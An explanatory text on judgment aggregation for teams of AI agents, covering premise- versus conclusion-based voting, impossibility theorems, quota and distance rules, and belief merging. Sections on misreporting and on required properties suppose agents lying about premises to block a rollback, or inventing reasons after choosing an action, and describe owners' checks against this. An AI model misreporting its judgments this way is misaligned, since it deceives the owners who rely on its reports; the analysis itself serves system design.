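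The proof has two steps. First, an unbiased procedure is equally accurate whichever premises are true, so its accuracy doesn't depend on the priors, and one can compare procedures under any convenient priors. Second, if all combinations of true and false premises are equally likely beforehand, the votes most strongly support the combination in which each premise has its majority answer, which is the one the premise-based procedure picks.

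This theorem is about judging every premise correctly, so it doesn't contradict the cases in which the conclusion-based procedure leads to the right action more often. Hartmann and Sprenger found that the premise-based procedure's gain over the situation-based procedure is often small. They suggest using the situation-based procedure where a decision needs visible support, because the premise-based result may be a set of beliefs that hardly any voter holds.

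### How often the two votes conflict

The choice of procedure would hardly matter if the two rarely conflicted. Conflicts run in only one direction, so their probability is the difference between the two columns of the accuracy table. For seven agents of competence 0.7, the probability of a conflict is 29% when both premises are true, 7% when only one is, and about 1% when neither is.

*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2001) calculates the probability of a conflict for groups of many sizes. If each agent is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of beliefs about two premises, the probability is 9% for a group of three and 22% for a group of eleven, and it approaches 25% as groups grow. Small changes in the agents' probabilities can greatly change this limit. If the chance that an agent accepts both premises rises from 25%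 to 26% and the chance of rejecting both falls to 24%, the probability of a conflict approaches 100% as groups grow, though it is still only 61% for a group of 1,501.

List proved that if both premises are true and every agent's competence lies between 0.5 and a threshold of √0.5, or about 0.71, a conflict becomes certain as the group grows. The premise-based procedure approaches perfect accuracy, while the conclusion-based one approaches zero. At a competence of 0.7, just below the threshold, the conclusion-based procedure's accuracy falls from 0.48 with seven agents to about 0.42 with 101 and 0.26 with 1,001. Under these conditions, running more copies of an agent would make a majority vote on the action less accurate.

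The threshold rises with the number of premises, because an agent has to be right about all of them. For k premises it is the k-th root of 0.5, which is 0.87 for five premises and 0.93 for ten. List also shows that voting on three premises can approve an action that every agent rejects. If each of three agents rejects a different premise, every premise passes by 2 to 1. A plan that rests on ten assumptions could pass in the same way.

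Data on actual conflicts is scarce. List cites a study of three related environmental proposals in a 1990 California referendum. Voters accepted two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of those sampled had voted for that combination. This shows that majority votes on separate proposals can produce a combination few people want, though it was not a discursive dilemma because no further conclusion depended on the results.

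List's calculations assume that all agents draw their beliefs from the same probabilities. *The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes* (Liu and Xia, 2022) drops that assumption. In its model, an adversary chooses each agent's probabilities from a permitted set, so the agents' leanings can be related in any way, and each vote is then drawn independently. As the number of agents n grows, the worst-case probability of a conflict is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, or doesn't vanish. This result holds for any number of premises and any logical rule.

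Two of their examples show when conflicts persist if the action needs both premises. If every agent has at least a 64% chance of accepting both premises, the chance of a conflict falls exponentially as the number of agents grows. If the adversary can choose only between equal chances for all four combinations and a mix with a 4% chance of rejecting both premises and 32% for each other combination, conflicts persist however many agents vote. So a conflict is mainly a risk when each agent is unsure about the whole argument, even if most agents are right about each part.

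### Who decides what counts as a premise

The premise-based procedure needs a list of premises, and whoever writes the list can change the result. Suppose that, of the five agents that blame the new release, three blame a memory leak and two a faulty setting, and each group rejects the other's explanation. If the agents vote on "the release caused the fault", it passes by 5 to 2. If they vote on the two explanations instead, the leak fails by 3 to 4 and the setting by 2 to 5, so the release is ruled out as the cause and left running. Bovens and Rabinowicz call the procedure unstable for this reason and leave open how serious the problem is. The conclusion-based procedure avoids this instability because the agents vote only once.

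A reasonable reply is to ask the agents only about what the action depends on. A rollback removes both the leak and the faulty setting, so the agents don't need to agree on which one is to blame. If the proposal were to patch the leak, they should be asked that question. The owners should also settle the list of questions before they see any votes, so that nobody can word them to get a preferred result. For courts, *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) suggests a "metavote", in which the judges first discuss and vote on which procedure to use. They would consider, among other things, whether the issues are independent, how serious the consequences are, and whether the outcome or its rationale matters more.

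Agents may also support the same action for reasons that can't all be right. Suppose three agents want to take the service offline because a disk is failing, two because an attacker has broken in, and two see no reason to do it. The action passes by 5 to 2, but neither diagnosis has a majority. One could object that the five votes shouldn't be counted together, since the two camps would do different things once the service was offline. But if either danger justifies the shutdown, it seems reckless to reject it because the agents disagree about which danger is present.

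List's results for the time-clock type of case apply here if the agents judge the two dangers separately. They mirror the earlier table. With seven agents of competence 0.7, the conclusion-based procedure is right 96% of the time if one danger is real, and the premise-based procedure 89%. If neither danger is real, the figures are 48% and 76%. So a majority for an action without a majority for any reason supports minor precautions better than drastic ones.

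### Premises that depend on each other

If the premises are logically linked, the premise votes can contradict each other before anyone derives an action. Suppose seven agents agree that the fault has exactly one of three causes, and three choose the leak, two the setting and two a broken cable. In separate yes-or-no votes, no cause gets a majority, so the group concludes both that one of the three is the cause and that none of them is. Endriss shows that the premise-based procedure is guaranteed to be consistent if the premises are basic statements that can be true or false in any combination. Mutually exclusive causes don't meet this condition. The remedy is to treat them as one question with three answers and decide it by plurality, which selects the leak.

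Evidence can also link premises. For example, a release that corrupts records may both cause the fault and make it risky to roll back. Hartmann and Sprenger's theorem allows for this, as long as the agents' errors remain independent.

However, an agent that misreads the logs may get both premises wrong. In the extreme case, each agent is right about both premises with probability 0.7 and wrong about both otherwise. The two procedures then always give the same result, because agents that agree on one premise also agree on the other. When both premises are true, each procedure is right 87% of the time. The advantage of voting on premises therefore depends on agents being wrong about different premises.

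Errors that spread across agents are worse because they can distort both the vote on the reasons and the vote on the action. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes examining the agents' reasoning where it diverges instead of counting answers. This method belongs with systems for merging reasoning steps.

### Misreporting a premise to steer the action

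The premise-based procedure gives agents a reason to lie. Two of the seven agents believe that the release caused the fault but oppose the rollback because they expect it to lose data. If they answer honestly, both premises pass and the owners roll back. If both falsely deny that the release caused the fault, that premise fails 3 to 4 and the owners don't roll back. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that this kind of strategic vote is impossible under the conclusion-based procedure, where an agent that opposes the rollback votes against it directly.

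Whether an agent gains from a lie depends on what it wants. Endriss considers judges who want the group's answers to differ from their own on as few questions as possible, counting both premises and conclusions. In his example, a judge who falsely accepts one premise gets two conclusions accepted, so the group disagrees with the judge on three questions instead of four. For such judges, finding out whether a useful lie exists is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because it concerns the hardest cases with long logical formulas. With two premises, an agent can work out the useful lie at once.

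Misreporting matters most when the agents serve different owners, or when an attacker may control one of them. The owners can ask for evidence with each answer, such as the log entry that links the fault to the release. They can also ask different agents about each premise without revealing what depends on the answer. An agent asked only whether the old release can read the current records doesn't know which answer would block a rollback. But it also lacks context that might help it answer correctly. The general impossibility theorem shows that no voting rule removes every such difficulty without giving up something else.

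### What each procedure requires of AI agents

Both procedures require the agents to share the rule that connects the premises to the action. If one agent would accept some data loss to restore service quickly, its vote on the rollback reflects a different goal, and its votes on the premises can't show this. The premise-based procedure at least applies the owners' rule in the same way to all agents, whereas under the conclusion-based procedure each agent applies the rule privately. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that voters might ignore an agreed criterion or add their own, which a vote on the action alone would not reveal.

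The premise-based procedure requires agents to state their real reasons. Suppose they choose an action first and then write reasons to match. Three favor the rollback and accept both premises. Four oppose it, and each picks one of the two premises at random to reject. The rollback fails only if all four pick the same premise, which has a probability of 1 in 8. The other 7 times in 8, both premises pass and the minority wins because its opponents rejected different premises. Even a single supporter would beat six opponents if the six split evenly between the premises, which has a probability of 0.31.

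The owners can test for this by changing a premise. If an agent rejected the rollback over data loss, they can tell it to assume a complete backup exists and ask again. If it still rejects the rollback while accepting the other premise, data loss was not its real reason, or at least not its only one. The owners can also ask about the premises before mentioning any action, so the agent has less to rationalize.

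Recording the premise votes before the agents talk to each other also helps. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports an experiment on cases that a language model judged correctly when it had all the facts. After several agents discussed these cases, the final judgment was wrong in 19.2% of them because facts needed for the right answer had dropped out of the discussion. The agents can therefore agree on an action after losing the evidence for it. A record of the earlier votes would show which premises the group had accepted.

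Such a record also shows the owners what to check when the two votes conflict. They could restore a copy of the database on a spare server and see whether the old release can read it. If the copy loses records, the rollback is wrong by the agents' own rule, even though five of the seven agents expected no loss.

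## Why no rule keeps every desirable property

The premise vote can overrule most of the agents on the action, and the action vote can contradict what most of them believe. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that no other rule avoids both problems while keeping a few basic properties of majority voting.

### The model and its conditions

The agenda is the set of statements the group must judge, together with their negations. For the web service, it contains p, q, "both p and q" and the three negations. Under the agents' shared rule, accepting "both p and q" means choosing to roll back. An agent's judgment set is the set of statements it accepts. It is consistent if all its statements can be true together, and complete if it contains each statement or its negation. Each of the seven agents has a complete and consistent judgment set. The majority accepts p, q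 and "not both", a set that is complete but inconsistent.

Statements can also describe actions. In *A generalised model of judgment aggregation*, Dietrich (2004) allows statements that the group itself can decide to make true or not, such as a central bank board's statement that it will cut interest rates. "The plan includes a rollback" is a statement of this kind.

The designer of an agent system would want an aggregation rule to meet these conditions:

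- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of complete and consistent judgment sets. Nobody can foresee how the agents will disagree.
- **Anonymity:** if two agents swap judgment sets, the result stays the same. When the agents are copies of one model, there is no reason to count run 3 more than run 5.
- **Neutrality:** if exactly the same agents accept two statements, the group accepts both or neither. Then it makes no difference whether the owners ask if a rollback is safe or if it is unsafe.
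- **Independence:** the group's judgment on a statement depends only on the agents' judgments on that statement. Whoever writes the list of questions then can't change one answer by adding or removing other questions.
- **Collective rationality:** the result is complete and consistent. A program that carries out a plan needs a yes or no for each step, and it can't follow contradictory instructions.

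Mongin (2018) notes in *Judgment Aggregation* that one can defend independence as a protection against the question-writer, but that the choice of language for the statements can still influence the result.

### The theorem and its proof

List and Pettit proved that no rule meets all five conditions if the agenda contains p, q, "both p and q" and their negations. An example with three agents shows why.

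By independence, the group's judgment on a statement depends only on which agents accept it. By neutrality, the same groups of agents are sufficient for every statement. By anonymity, only the number of agents matters. So any two statements with equal numbers of votes must get the same verdict. Now suppose the agents judge as follows:

| | p | q | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
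| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |

The statements p, q and "not both" each have two votes, so the group must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is inconsistent. Accepting none is also inconsistent, because completeness then requires the group to accept "not p", "not q" and "both".

The proof does not assume that two votes out of three are enough, so it also covers rules other than majority voting. One such rule accepts whatever an odd number of agents accept. For the seven agents and the web service, this rule happens to give a consistent answer, because p and q have five votes each and "both" has three. But suppose three agents accept both premises, one accepts only p, one accepts only q and two accept neither. Then p, q and "not both" have four votes each, and their negations have three. The rule therefore accepts "not p", "not q" and "both", which contradict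 each other. Endriss uses this pattern of votes to prove the theorem for any odd number of agents. With an even number, a tie is enough to show that no rule can meet the conditions, because a statement and its negation then have equal support.

### Rankings, Condorcet and Arrow

The same contradiction appears when agents rank plans. Suppose three agents rank a rollback, a patch and waiting:

| | Roll back better than patch? | Patch better than wait? | Roll back better than wait? |
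|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: roll back, patch, wait | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2: patch, wait, roll back | no | yes | no |
| Agent 3: wait, roll back, patch | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority prefers the rollback to the patch, the patch to waiting, and waiting to the rollback. This is Condorcet's paradox. Whichever plan the owners choose, two of the three agents prefer some other plan.

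Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other rules can't reliably avoid the problem either. With three or more options, no rule can turn every set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting three conditions: it ranks one option above another whenever every voter does, it ranks any two options only by how the voters rank those two, and it has no dictator, meaning a voter whose preferences always prevail.

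*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) compares List and Pettit's theorem with Arrow's and finds that neither follows directly from the other. List and Pettit's theorem requires equal treatment of all agents and all statements, a stronger requirement than Arrow's, but it doesn't need his condition on unanimous preferences. Later theorems on judgments are more general, and *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) shows that one of them contains Arrow's result for rankings without ties as a special case.

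*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) goes too far in inferring from Arrow's theorem that teams of language models can have no optimal way of deciding. The theorem is about combining rankings, but agents that solve a problem usually submit one answer each. Arrow's conditions also do not concern accuracy, and when one answer is correct, the best rule is the one that finds it most often. A rule that violates independence can still be right more often than its rivals, as the premise-based procedure showed.

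### When majority voting is safe

A minimal inconsistency is a set of statements that can't all be true, but that becomes consistent if any one of them is dropped. An example is p, q and "not both p and q". Endriss presents a theorem by Nehring and Puppe that, with an odd number of agents, majority voting always gives a consistent result if and only if no minimal inconsistency in the agenda contains more than two statements.

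If every agent is consistent, majority voting cannot accept two statements that contradict each other, because any two majorities share at least one agent, who would have to accept both. Three majorities need not all share an agent. If three statements are inconsistent together but any two are compatible, each of three agents can reject a different statement, and all three statements still pass.

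*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) gives a version that is easier to apply to constraints. When every voter respects a constraint, the majority result is guaranteed to respect it if and only if the constraint can be written as a list of conditions that each involve at most two yes-or-no questions.

For plans, the questions become "does the plan include step x?" The following classification is an inference from the theorem, which concerns yes-or-no questions in general:

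| Constraint on the steps | Combination it forbids | Majority vote on each step |
|---|---|---|
| not both x and y | x, y | safe |
| x requires y | x, no y | safe |
| at most two of x, y and z | x, y, z | unsafe |
| x and y together require z | x, y, no z | unsafe |
| x requires y or z | x, no y, no z | unsafe |

Majority voting on each step preserves a requirement that one step needs two others, because "x requires y and z" splits into "x requires y" and "x requires z". It can violate a requirement that applies only when two steps occur together, or one that either of two steps can meet. Majority voting can also fail to produce a consistent order. If three agents propose the same three steps in different orders, majorities can put x before y, y before z, and z before x.

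Endriss reports that checking an arbitrary agenda for safety is computationally very hard. But a designer who can write every constraint in one of the safe forms doesn't need to check how the constraints interact, because Grandi's theorem covers any list of such constraints.

The guarantee also assumes that every proposal respects the constraints. *Collective Discrete Optimisation as Judgment Aggregation* (Boes, Colley and colleagues, 2021) separates the constraints on individual ballots from those on the outcome. If the agents don't know that two steps conflict, most of them may propose both, and the majority plan will be infeasible even though the constraint is of a kind the guarantee covers.

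Boes and colleagues also point out that leaving an item off a ballot may be an abstention rather than a vote against it. An agent that doesn't list "notify customers" may simply not have thought of it. Counting silence as a no can remove a step that nobody objects to. The owners can avoid this by collecting all the proposed steps and asking every agent about each one.

### An infeasible plan made of feasible proposals

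A contradiction can arise without any premises. Suppose three agents have time for only two of three steps: a snapshot (a saved copy of the database), a rollback, and a database software patch that works with either release.

| | Snapshot | Roll back | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Every proposal is feasible, but the majority plan has three steps and nobody proposed it. Grandi uses the same pattern of votes to show how a budget can fail. The votes also don't indicate which step to drop, because each step has two votes and each pair of steps has one supporter. A rule that treats all agents and all steps alike can therefore only declare a tie. The owners need more information to choose a plan, for example that a rollback without a snapshot could lose data.

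A more dangerous case arises when a step needs one of two safeguards. Suppose a rollback requires either a snapshot or an external backup. Three of seven agents propose a snapshot and a rollback, three propose an external backup and a rollback, and one proposes to wait. The rollback gets six votes and each safeguard gets three. A majority vote on each step produces a rollback with no safeguard, which all seven agents would reject.

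### Why weighted votes don't help

Giving up anonymity, for example by giving better agents more votes, is not always enough to keep the other conditions without a dictator. According to Endriss, if the agenda has any minimal inconsistency of three or more statements, dictatorships are the only complete and consistent rules that are neutral, independent and monotonic. A rule is monotonic if extra support never turns an accepted statement into a rejected one.

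The proof can use the agenda with p, q and "both". Call a group of agents decisive if their votes are enough to get a statement accepted. Let C and D be two decisive groups, and suppose that

- agents in both groups accept p and q,
- agents in C but not in D accept only p, and
- all other agents accept only q.

Suppose C and D are decisive groups, everyone in C accepts p, and everyone in D accepts q. The collective must then accept both premises and, to be consistent, also "p and q", which only the agents in both C and D accept. So the overlap of two decisive groups is also decisive. Completeness implies that whenever the agents split into two camps, one camp is decisive. If the smallest decisive group had two or more members, the agents could be split into camps that divide it, and its overlap with the decisive camp would be a smaller decisive group. So the smallest decisive group has only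 one member, the dictator.

With three agents and weights of 3, 2 and 2, any two agents outvote the third, so the result is the same as an ordinary majority vote, which again produces the infeasible three-step plan. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the agent with weight 4 always wins.

List summarizes four theorems of this type. All of them assume universal domain and a complete, consistent result.

| Further conditions on the rule | Agenda | Rules that remain |
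|---|---|---|
| neutral, independent, monotonic | has a minimal inconsistency of three or more statements | dictatorships |
| neutral, independent | the same, and even-number-negatable | dictatorships and their exact opposites |
| independent, respects unanimity, monotonic | path-connected | dictatorships |
| independent, respects unanimity | path-connected and even-number-negatable | dictatorships |

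An agenda is even-number-negatable if it contains a minimal inconsistent set of statements that becomes consistent when one negates an even number of them. For example, the set "p, q, not both" becomes consistent when one negates p and q. List notes that very few agendas lack this property. An agenda is path-connected if a chain of implications leads from every statement to every other, where each link may use other statements from the agenda as assumptions. Rankings of three or more options are path-connected. Mongin shows that the court case is too, once the judges also vote on the legal rule.

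The web-service agenda is not path-connected, since the agents have already settled the rule and no chain leads from "not p" to p. The agenda with the two-step limit is not path-connected either. In both cases, the owners can have an aggregation rule that satisfies independence and has no dictator if they give up neutrality.

### The ways out

Each way out gives up at least one condition. In the three-step example they lead to different results:

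| Condition given up | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| universal domain | majority vote, used only if the plan is feasible | no plan |
| completeness | accept a yes or a no only if all three agents agree | no decision on any step |
| neutrality | include a step only if all three agents want it | a plan with no steps |
| anonymity | follow Agent 1 | snapshot, roll back |
| neutrality and independence | decide on the snapshot first, then the rollback, then the patch | snapshot, roll back |
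| independence | choose the feasible plan closest to the proposals | three-way tie |

**Limiting the disagreement.** Majority voting fails only for some combinations of votes. List and Pettit (2002) describe one pattern that is always safe, in which the agents can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority then agrees with the middle agent on everything, and because that agent is consistent, so is the majority. Agents that differ only in how cautious they are might line up like this. Under Endriss's more general test, majority voting is safe if every minimally inconsistent set of statements contains two that no agent accepts together. For instance, if no agent proposes both the rollback and the patch, a majority vote can't select all three steps.

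The owners can also take the vote and check the result, which takes little effort when a program can test whether a plan is feasible. They still need a second method for results that fail the check. List and Pettit mention discussion as a way to bring the agents closer together, but the agents may converge on a mistake.

**Higher quotas and incomplete plans.** If the largest minimal inconsistency has k statements, a quota above (k − 1)/k of the agents guarantees consistency. For k = 3, the quota is three of three agents, five of seven, or 21 of 30. With seven agents, three inconsistent statements would need 15 votes to all pass, but consistent agents can each accept at most two of them, which gives at most 14 votes. List and Pettit's original formula used the total number of questions for k, so with ten yes-or-no questions and seven agents it required unanimity even if the largest minimal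 inconsistency had only three statements.

The drawback is that some questions stay open. With a quota of five, the seven agents accept p and q but neither "both" nor "not both", so the owners accept the reasons for a rollback without deciding whether to do one. They could require the group to accept whatever follows from its other judgments. But List reports that, if the other conditions stay in place, only oligarchies meet this requirement. In an oligarchy, the group accepts exactly what a fixed set of agents all accept. Under anonymity, that set must include every agent, so any single agent can block any statement.

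The owners could leave out of the plan every step that misses the quota. This works for a limit on the number of steps, because removing steps never exceeds the limit. But the quota rises with the limit, and if seven agents may each choose up to six steps, every step needs all seven votes. Leaving out steps can also remove a safeguard. In the example with two possible safeguards and a quota of five, the rollback passes with six votes but the snapshot and the external backup both fail, so the plan includes the rollback without either safeguard.

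**Treating yes and no differently.** If the owners drop neutrality, they can give every agent a veto. The group then accepts each of p, q and the rollback only if all seven agents accept it, and otherwise accepts its negation. The result is always complete and consistent, and the rule is anonymous and independent. However, the group almost never approves the rollback. If both premises are true and each agent judges each one correctly with probability 0.7, independently, all seven support the rollback with probability 0.49⁷, or about 0.7%. A single faulty agent can also block every rollback. A veto therefore suits actions that can be delayed and would do great harm if taken by mistake.

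**Naming a leader.** A leader's plan is feasible if the leader is competent, but the owners lose most of the benefit of having several agents. The leader is also a single point of failure. List and Pettit suggest a more limited role, in which the leader decides only when the votes conflict, and the other members can appeal. In the three-step example, the leader would only choose which step to drop.

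**Fixing an order of questions.** List describes a rule that takes the questions in a set order and decides each by majority, unless earlier answers already settle it. Premise voting is a special case in which the premises come first. The result is consistent, but it depends on the order. If the snapshot and the rollback come first, the plan leaves out the patch. If the patch and the snapshot come first, it leaves out the rollback. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the plan. An order can be justified when some questions need to be settled before others, for example when the owners want to protect the data before they change anything. The owners should fix the order, like the list of premises, before they see the proposals.

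Boes and colleagues describe a version that adds steps in order of support, starting with the most popular, and skips any that would make the plan infeasible. Nobody has to choose an order in advance, but when steps have equal support, as in the three-step example, a tie-breaking rule determines their order.

The theorems assume yes-or-no answers. If agents report probabilities instead, List notes, their average is always coherent and satisfies the probabilistic versions of all the theorems' conditions. For example, if the seven agents are certain of their views and each reports 0 or 1, the averages are 0.71 for p, 0.71 for q and 0.43 for both, which are coherent. The contradiction returns if the owners convert each average into a yes or no at 0.5, because they then accept p and q separately but reject both together. They can avoid this by converting only the average for both, and rolling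 back if it is high enough to justify the risk.

Averaging has a different weakness. Seven independent agents that each report 0.7 give stronger evidence than one, but their average is still 0.7. In the earlier calculation, which assumed even prior odds, the probability that both premises are true was 0.86 given the seven agents' votes, twice the average of 0.43.

**Giving up independence** is the most promising way out, according to List, because the rule can then treat each agent's judgments as a whole. This allows premise voting, as well as distance rules, which select the feasible plan closest to all the proposals. The main drawback is that agents may gain by lying, as they can under premise voting. List reports a theorem that a rule is immune to such manipulation if and only if it is independent and monotonic, so every rule that gives up independence has this weakness.

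## Choosing the plan closest to all the proposals

A distance rule treats each proposal as a whole and searches for the best compromise. It measures how far every feasible plan is from each proposal, adds up the distances, and selects the plan with the smallest total. For proposals π₁ to πₙ and a plan distance d, this is the feasible plan π with the lowest value of

d(π, π₁) + d(π, π₂) + … + d(π, πₙ)

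The chosen plan is always feasible and consistent, because only feasible plans are candidates. But this method doesn't decide each step independently, so a vote on one step can change the outcome on another.

### The seven agents again

For yes-or-no judgments, the usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of questions on which two sets of answers differ. An agent that accepts both premises and recommends the rollback is at distance 2 from one that accepts only p, because they disagree about q and about the action. Four sets of answers respect the agents' shared rule:

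| Candidate | Three agents (both premises) | Two agents (only p) | Two agents (only q) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept both, roll back | 3 × 0 | 2 × 2 | 2 × 2 | 8 |
| accept only p | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 2 × 2 | 10 |
| accept only q | 3 × 2 | 2 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 10 |
| reject both | 3 × 3 | 2 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 13 |

The owners therefore roll back. The total is also the number of individual votes that a decision overrules. Rolling back overrules two votes on p, two on q and four on the action. Premise voting gives the same result here, but someone must first label the statements as premises and conclusions.

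The two methods can also disagree. In the earlier case, three agents each reject a different one of three premises, and premise voting approves an action that none of them recommends. If that action is a rollback, approving it has a total distance of 6 from the agents' views, because it contradicts each agent on one premise and on the action. Adopting any single agent's view has a total distance of only 4, so under the distance rule the owners don't roll back. The three agents' views tie, however, so the rule doesn't settle which premise is false.

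Endriss calls this the generalized Kemeny rule, after a method for combining rankings, and compares it with the Slater rule, which starts from the majority's answers and finds the nearest consistent set. For the web service, the majority accepts p and q but rejects the rollback. Changing any one of these answers restores consistency, so the Slater rule ends in a three-way tie. The Slater rule also ignores the size of the majorities, which can matter a lot. In Endriss's example, 21 judges all accept a conclusion that appears on their list in two wordings. One judge relies on an argument with one premise, ten on an argument with two, and ten on an argument with three. No premise has a majority. The Slater rule adopts the lone judge's premise, because that changes only one majority answer, while the Kemeny rule adopts the two-premise argument.

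### What a tie leaves open

Jamroga and Slavkovik's *Some Complexity Results for Distance-Based Judgment Aggregation* describes three robots that guard a building and see a person inside. An unauthorized person with malicious intent always counts as a dangerous intrusion.

| | Authorized? | Malicious? | Intrusion? | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | yes | yes | no | 4 |
| Robot 2 | no | no | no | 4 |
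| Robot 3 | no | yes | yes | 4 |
| Majority | no | yes | no | violates the constraint |

Any two robots differ on two questions, so adopting any robot's view gives a total of 4, and no other permitted set of answers has a lower total. (Jamroga and Slavkovik give the total as 3, which is the total for the forbidden majority answer.) The tie-breaking method then decides whether the alarm sounds. Always following Robot 1 gives that robot extra power. Drawing lots treats the robots equally, but the same evidence may then set off the alarm one night and not the next. It would be more sensible to choose the tied answer that does the least harm if it is wrong, and a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed intruder.

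Some ties are harmless. In the earlier example where a rollback requires a snapshot or an external backup, voting on each step produced a rollback with neither. The distance rule excludes that plan. A rollback with a snapshot and a rollback with an external backup tie at a distance of 8, and the owners can use either.

### Total, largest or smallest distance

Instead of minimizing a plan's total distance to the proposals, a rule can minimize its largest or smallest distance to any one proposal. Suppose six agents accept both premises and recommend the rollback, while a seventh, faulty agent rejects everything.

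| Candidate | Total | Largest | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept both, roll back | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| accept only one premise | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| reject both | 18 | 3 | 0 |

Minimizing the total distance gives a plan that follows the six agents' proposals, while minimizing the largest distance lets one faulty agent stop the rollback. Minimizing the largest distance protects the agent whose proposal is furthest from the chosen plan, which makes sense when the agents represent different owners who must all live with the result. But when the agents are estimating a fact, it gives the most influence to the agent whose estimate is furthest from the others.

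Minimizing the largest distance also produces many ties. With the three robots, it allows a fourth answer, that the person is authorized and harmless but the event is an intrusion, which differs from every robot's view on two questions. A refinement called leximax compares the largest distances first, then the second largest, and so on, which excludes the fourth answer. For the original seven agents, leximax selects the rollback, which is at distance 2 from four agents, compared with five for the next-best candidates.

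Minimizing the smallest distance only guarantees that the result is close to at least one proposal. Every feasible proposal scores 0, so the rule can't rank them. It becomes useful when events have made all the proposals infeasible and one of them needs repair. But if six good proposals each need a small repair and a faulty agent submits a plan that is feasible as it stands, the rule selects the faulty agent's plan.

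Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, worked out when an agent can gain by lying. An agent that would be satisfied with only one outcome can't gain when the rule minimizes total distance, whichever distance measure is used. Under leximax with Hamming distance, it sometimes can, even with only two agents. If agents also value near misses, they can sometimes gain by lying under either rule. The lie that works under premise voting also works when minimizing total distance. If the two agents that expect data loss also deny that the release caused the fault, rolling back has a total distance of 10 and accepting only q has a total of 8, so the owners leave the release in place.

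### Agents that would accept several outcomes

So far each agent has submitted one complete set of answers. Belief merging lets an agent submit every outcome it considers possible, or acceptable if the agents are merging goals. An agent's distance to a candidate is the distance from the candidate to the nearest outcome on the agent's list. The group adds up these distances for each candidate that satisfies the constraints and keeps the candidates with the smallest total.

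In an example from Everaere and colleagues, three friends decide whether to take a long holiday and whether to visit the seaside, the mountains, both or neither. Marie would accept a long holiday with both, a short one in the mountains, or a short one at home. Alain would accept a long holiday at the seaside or a short one in the mountains, and Pierre a long one at the seaside or a short one at home. Three outcomes tie with a total distance of 1, including the long seaside holiday, which Marie would not accept. If she conceals that she would accept a long holiday with both, her distance from the long seaside holiday rises from 1 to 2 and it drops out, leaving two outcomes she would accept. Because agents can gain by misreporting in this way, there is reason to be careful with merging when they serve different owners.

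Novaro, Grandi and colleagues (2018), in *Goal-Based Collective Decisions*, object that belief merging often leaves several plans tied, which is awkward for an automatic planner. They propose goal-based voting, in which each agent states a goal and splits one vote evenly among the outcomes that meet it. A majority then decides each step. In their example, Ann wants to visit a church, a museum and a park, Barbara wants only the park, and Camille wants exactly one place but doesn't mind which. If Camille has to name a place and picks the museum, majority voting sends the group to both the museum and the park. If she can state her goal instead, she adds a third of a vote to each place, so the park gets 2⅓ votes out of 3, the others get 1⅓ each, and the group visits only the park. Belief merging selects the same plan. But Novaro and colleagues assume that every combination of steps is feasible,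 which is rarely true of repair plans.

*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) lists goals and joint plans among the things cooperating agents could decide by aggregating judgments. One application is forming group intentions, where a group intends a goal if it has chosen the goal and is committed to pursuing it. On one view, most members must hold the goal themselves, while on another they only have to agree that it is the group's goal. Judgment aggregation suits the second view, and it can supply reasons along with the goal. The seven agents would adopt "p, q, roll back" as a package, even though four of them individually oppose the rollback. If a test then showed that the old release loses data, the group would know it had lost a reason for its plan and should reconsider.

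### Picking one of the proposals

A full search can return a plan that nobody proposed. Suppose three agents propose the following:

- Agent 1: take the service offline, restore the database, upgrade the database software.
- Agent 2: restore the database.
- Agent 3: upgrade the database software.

The closest plan is to restore and upgrade while the service stays online. It differs from each proposal by one step, so its total distance is 3. But suppose it is safe to do either job on a running service but not both, which is why Agent 1 takes the service offline. If nobody has written this constraint down, the search returns a dangerous plan that no agent would endorse.

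The medoid is the proposal with the smallest total distance to the other proposals. Choosing it avoids this problem, because a single agent designed the whole plan. Here the three proposals tie with a total distance of 4, and all are safe. An agent can still design a bad plan, so the owners should check the medoid for feasibility too.

If the distance obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third plan is never shorter than the direct distance, restricting the choice to the proposals never doubles the total. Let T be the total for the plan with the smallest total distance to the proposals, whether or not an agent proposed it. The distance between two proposals is at most the sum of their distances to that plan. Adding this up over all pairs shows that the average total for the n proposals is at most 2(n − 1)/n × T, and the medoid's total is no larger than this average.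 For three agents the limit is 4/3 of T, which matches the ratio of 4 to 3 in the example.

### Minimum Bayes risk

Researchers in speech recognition and translation use the same idea and call it minimum Bayes risk. The risk of an answer is its expected distance from an answer drawn at random from the model. Comparing an answer with every possible text is impossible, so researchers draw N samples and pick the medoid, the sample with the smallest average distance to the rest. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) contrasts this with choosing the most probable text, which doesn't reliably match what people prefer. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a theoretical guarantee that expected quality improves with more samples at a rate of 1/√N, so halving the remaining shortfall may take four times as many samples. The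 number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of N.

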